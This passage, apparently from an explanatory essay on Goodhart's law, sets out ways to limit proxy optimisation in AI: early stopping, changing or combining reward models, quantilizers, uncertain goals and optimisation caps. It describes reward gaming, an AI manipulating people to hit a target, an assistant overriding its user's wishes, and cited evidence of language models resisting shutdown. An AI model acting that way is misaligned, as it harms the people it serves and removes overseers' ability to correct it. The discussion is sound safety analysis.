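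Training first moves the agent straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the two directions are less than 90° apart. When the agent hits a wall, it slides along the wall in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true reward.

Suppose the developers know that the true direction is within 30° of the proxy's. A step less than 60° away from the proxy's direction must then be less than 90° away from the true one, so it can't do harm. A step at a wider angle might. More generally, if the two directions are at most θ apart, the developers should stop when:

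proxy gain per unit of movement < sin θ × the largest possible gain

At 30°, they stop when the proxy is rising at less than half its greatest possible rate. At 10°, they can continue until it is rising at less than about 17% of that rate, so they can go further with a more accurate proxy.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. This happens because the rule stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could fall, even though most of them would have kept rising.

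The developers also have to know θ. They could estimate it by asking experts to judge some of the agent's behaviour, but that is difficult if the experts overlook the same things that the proxy leaves out. If the developers set θ too low, the rule may do no better than unlimited training.

### Changing the measure along the way

Instead of stopping, people could keep changing what they pursue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as how much true utility rises for each extra unit of budget spent on it. Their rule is to pursue only the most and least sensitive features, hold everything else constant, and then choose the features again.

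In the recommendation website example, the squares of the four features can't add up to more than 100, so the scarcest feature is always the most sensitive. The table applies the rule from the earlier starting point.

| Features pursued | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Revenue and diversity | 5.24 | 3 | 5.24 | 6 | 19.49 |
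| Engagement and well-being | 5.24 | 4.74 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.97 |
| Revenue and engagement | 5 | 5 | 5.24 | 4.74 | 19.99 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

The site reaches the best possible state even though each proxy covers only two features. When it pursues revenue and engagement the whole time, it ends at 14.1.

Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the measurements the rule needs. The designers left out well-being because they couldn't measure it, but the rule requires them to pursue it in two of the steps, hold it constant in the others, and know how much it matters in every state.

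Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a less demanding version, in which people pursue only the features they currently care most about and update the list often. People still have to know which features those are, and the system must not waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. This speed limit would also help the council with its late survey, but it would make AI less useful by slowing it down.

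Neth accepts that changing a proxy can sometimes prevent harm. When an AI system passes an intelligence test without being generally intelligent, sceptics who ask for a different test are often accused of moving the goalposts. Neth thinks that changing the test is also often a reasonable way to correct an imperfect proxy.

### Using several measures at once

People could also use several proxies and require good results on all of them. Suppose developers score each answer with five reward models and count only the lowest score. If each model has a 10% chance of overrating a particular kind of bad answer, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five overrate it is 1 in 100,000. But if the models learned from the same raters, who all liked confident answers, they may share the mistake, and the chance could be close to 10%.

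Neth notes that machine-learning researchers already use sets of proxies, but that a set can still miss things nobody can measure. Adding another reward model wouldn't help if none of the raters had noticed something valuable.

### Choosing something good enough

The American economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people often take the first option they find that is good enough, rather than looking for the best one. He called this satisficing. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer above £300,000 without waiting for a higher one.

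Setting a fixed target reduces the pressure for ever higher scores, but it doesn't restrict how anyone reaches the target. Chicago's schools only had to reach a minimum score to avoid probation, and some teachers still cheated. An AI system told to bring a town's loneliness score below 3 might do it by persuading people that they like being alone.

Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that also restricts the method. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of a system told to make money on the stock market, without regard to whether it accidentally causes a crash. A maximiser would cause a crash if that made the most money. Taylor's alternative, a "quantilizer", starts from actions that people broadly trust, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top few per cent.

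With 10,000 equally likely actions and a cutoff of 1%, a quantilizer picks one of the best 100 at random. This raises the chance of each of those 100 actions from one in 10,000 to one in 100 and rules out the rest. If some actions start out more likely than others, those that make the cutoff keep their relative chances. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) applies the same principle to actions that tie at the cutoff.

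Let P(a) be the chance of action a in the trusted set, Q(a) its chance under the quantilizer, q the share kept, and h(a) the harm it does, which can't be negative. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so:

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a)h(a)

With a cutoff of 1%, expected harm is at most 100 times what it would be if the system picked at random from the whole trusted set. Picking the best of 100 random draws has the same limit, since an action can't be chosen unless at least one draw produces it.

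That is reassuring if the trusted actions are very safe to begin with. Suppose a fund makes one large trade a day, and one in a billion of the trades its staff might choose would set off a crash costing £10 billion. The expected harm of an ordinary trade is £10, so the quantilizer's is at most a hundred times that, or £1,000. The quantilizer would cause a crash at most about once in 27,000 years on average. If its trades earn £50,000 more than ordinary ones, the extra risk is worth taking.

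An electricity grid could be very different. Suppose engineers draw up a plan every day, and one plan in 10,000 causes a national blackout, which means about one blackout every 27 years. The quantilizer could raise that to one plan in 100, or a blackout every few months. In this worst case, every dangerous plan scores in the top 1% on the proxy, which could happen if the proxy rewards low costs and the cheapest plans leave no spare capacity.

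*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. People can trust the heap without checking each apple, but they need to know where to get such a heap, how bad its errors are and how much risk to accept. As a quantilizer chooses from a smaller share of the actions, its results seem to improve while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers.

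Trusted actions can be taken from past behaviour, but past behaviour includes common mistakes. A quantilizer that learned from the doctors of 1800 would have prescribed bloodletting for many patients. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* includes a proxy that greatly overrates an output that is already common. With this proxy, even a method that can change the system's behaviour only within a fixed limit cuts the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.04, while the proxy score reaches 0.87.

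### Leaving the goal uncertain

A system that isn't sure what people want has a reason to ask them. Suppose an assistant could book Joan a trip that is worth 10 to her if she wants to go and −20 if she doesn't. If it asks and she says no, the result is 0. The table shows the expected value of booking without asking and of asking first.

| Chance that Joan wants the trip | Books without asking | Asks, and she is always right | Asks, and she is wrong a quarter of the time |
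|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.25 |

When the assistant is fairly unsure, asking Joan is better even if she makes mistakes. But when it is 90% sure and judges that she is often wrong, booking without asking is better by its own estimate. The same calculation applies if Joan answers by switching the assistant off. A system that expects people to choose well has a reason to let them stop it, but that reason weakens as the system becomes more confident in its own judgement.

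This would be fine if its confidence were justified. But suppose it considers many possible goals for Joan and none of them includes privacy. It could become very sure of what she wants and still tell her neighbours about her illness to arrange a lift.

Neth also warns that an AI system might not let people switch it off. He cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it's unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks ensuring that people can switch a system off is probably easier than finding the best proxy for every situation. But getting a system to learn people's preferences seems to him no easier than building a good proxy.

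Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's method also depends on this, because people can't update a proxy if the system stops them. Cross and colleagues suggest that designs such as quantilizers might be easier to correct, whereas a maximiser might resist any correction that would lower its score.

### What restraint costs

Holding back can lead to deaths. England's four-hour target probably saved thousands of lives. If ministers had dropped it when they first heard about patients waiting in ambulances, they would have stopped some gaming, but many more people might have died.

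Whether restraint is worth it depends on how bad the harm could be. Suppose stopping early always brings a gain of 75, while pursuing a proxy to the end brings 100 in four cases out of five and fails in the fifth. If failure only wipes out the gain, going on is still better, with an average of 80. Stopping early is better only if failure would leave people more than 25 points worse off than when they started. This favours restraint where failure could be catastrophic, but makes it hard to justify where people would lose only what they had gained.

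Another drawback of quantilizers is that they mostly choose things people might have done anyway. A system limited to engineers' usual choices would probably never have rewritten Bun.

Competition makes restraint harder. Suppose a charity decides that its visitors can each see eight people a day without rushing, while a rival promises 12. If the council pays per visit and can't judge the quality of the visits, it may give the rival the contract. The first charity then loses its income, and clients get rushed visits anyway. The council could prevent this by refusing to pay for more than eight visits a day per visitor. But no single authority can set such a limit for every company and country that develops AI.

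### A limit on optimisation

*Take Goodhart Seriously* calls for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. It argues that nobody can know in advance when more optimisation will start to do harm, or when a system will become too capable for people to control. Since losing control could be irreversible, developers can't safely find these points by passing them. They could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or use a model too small to be optimised beyond a certain point.

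Both methods deliberately make a model worse at meeting its objective. That can help when the objective is faulty, as with the charity's system that favoured the clients staff knew best. But a smaller or less trained model might also be worse at recognising an emergency.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* doesn't address this proposal directly, but it points out that not every proxy becomes harmful, which is a reason to doubt that one limit would suit every system. It recommends testing a proxy under the optimization pressure and in the kinds of situation it will face in use. Most of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments likewise showed no fall in the true reward, though they were run in small artificial worlds.

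It may also be possible to estimate some limits in advance. The formula from Aouad and colleagues gives a rough estimate for reward models, but it won't help if the raters' choices are a poor guide to what is good.

Marklund and colleagues prove that an imperfect objective can still be useful to a suitably limited agent, which gives some theoretical support for limiting agents. But the proof shows only that such an objective exists. Developers would still have to find it and decide how tight the limit should be.

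*Take Goodhart Seriously* leaves a similar gap. Without knowing where the breaking point is, nobody can tell whether a margin is wide enough. Developers could test many systems under increasing pressure and stop when results get worse, as long as they can undo the damage. Where they can't undo it, the case for a limit is much stronger, but they would have to set the limit without knowing how much good they were giving up or whether they had already gone too far.
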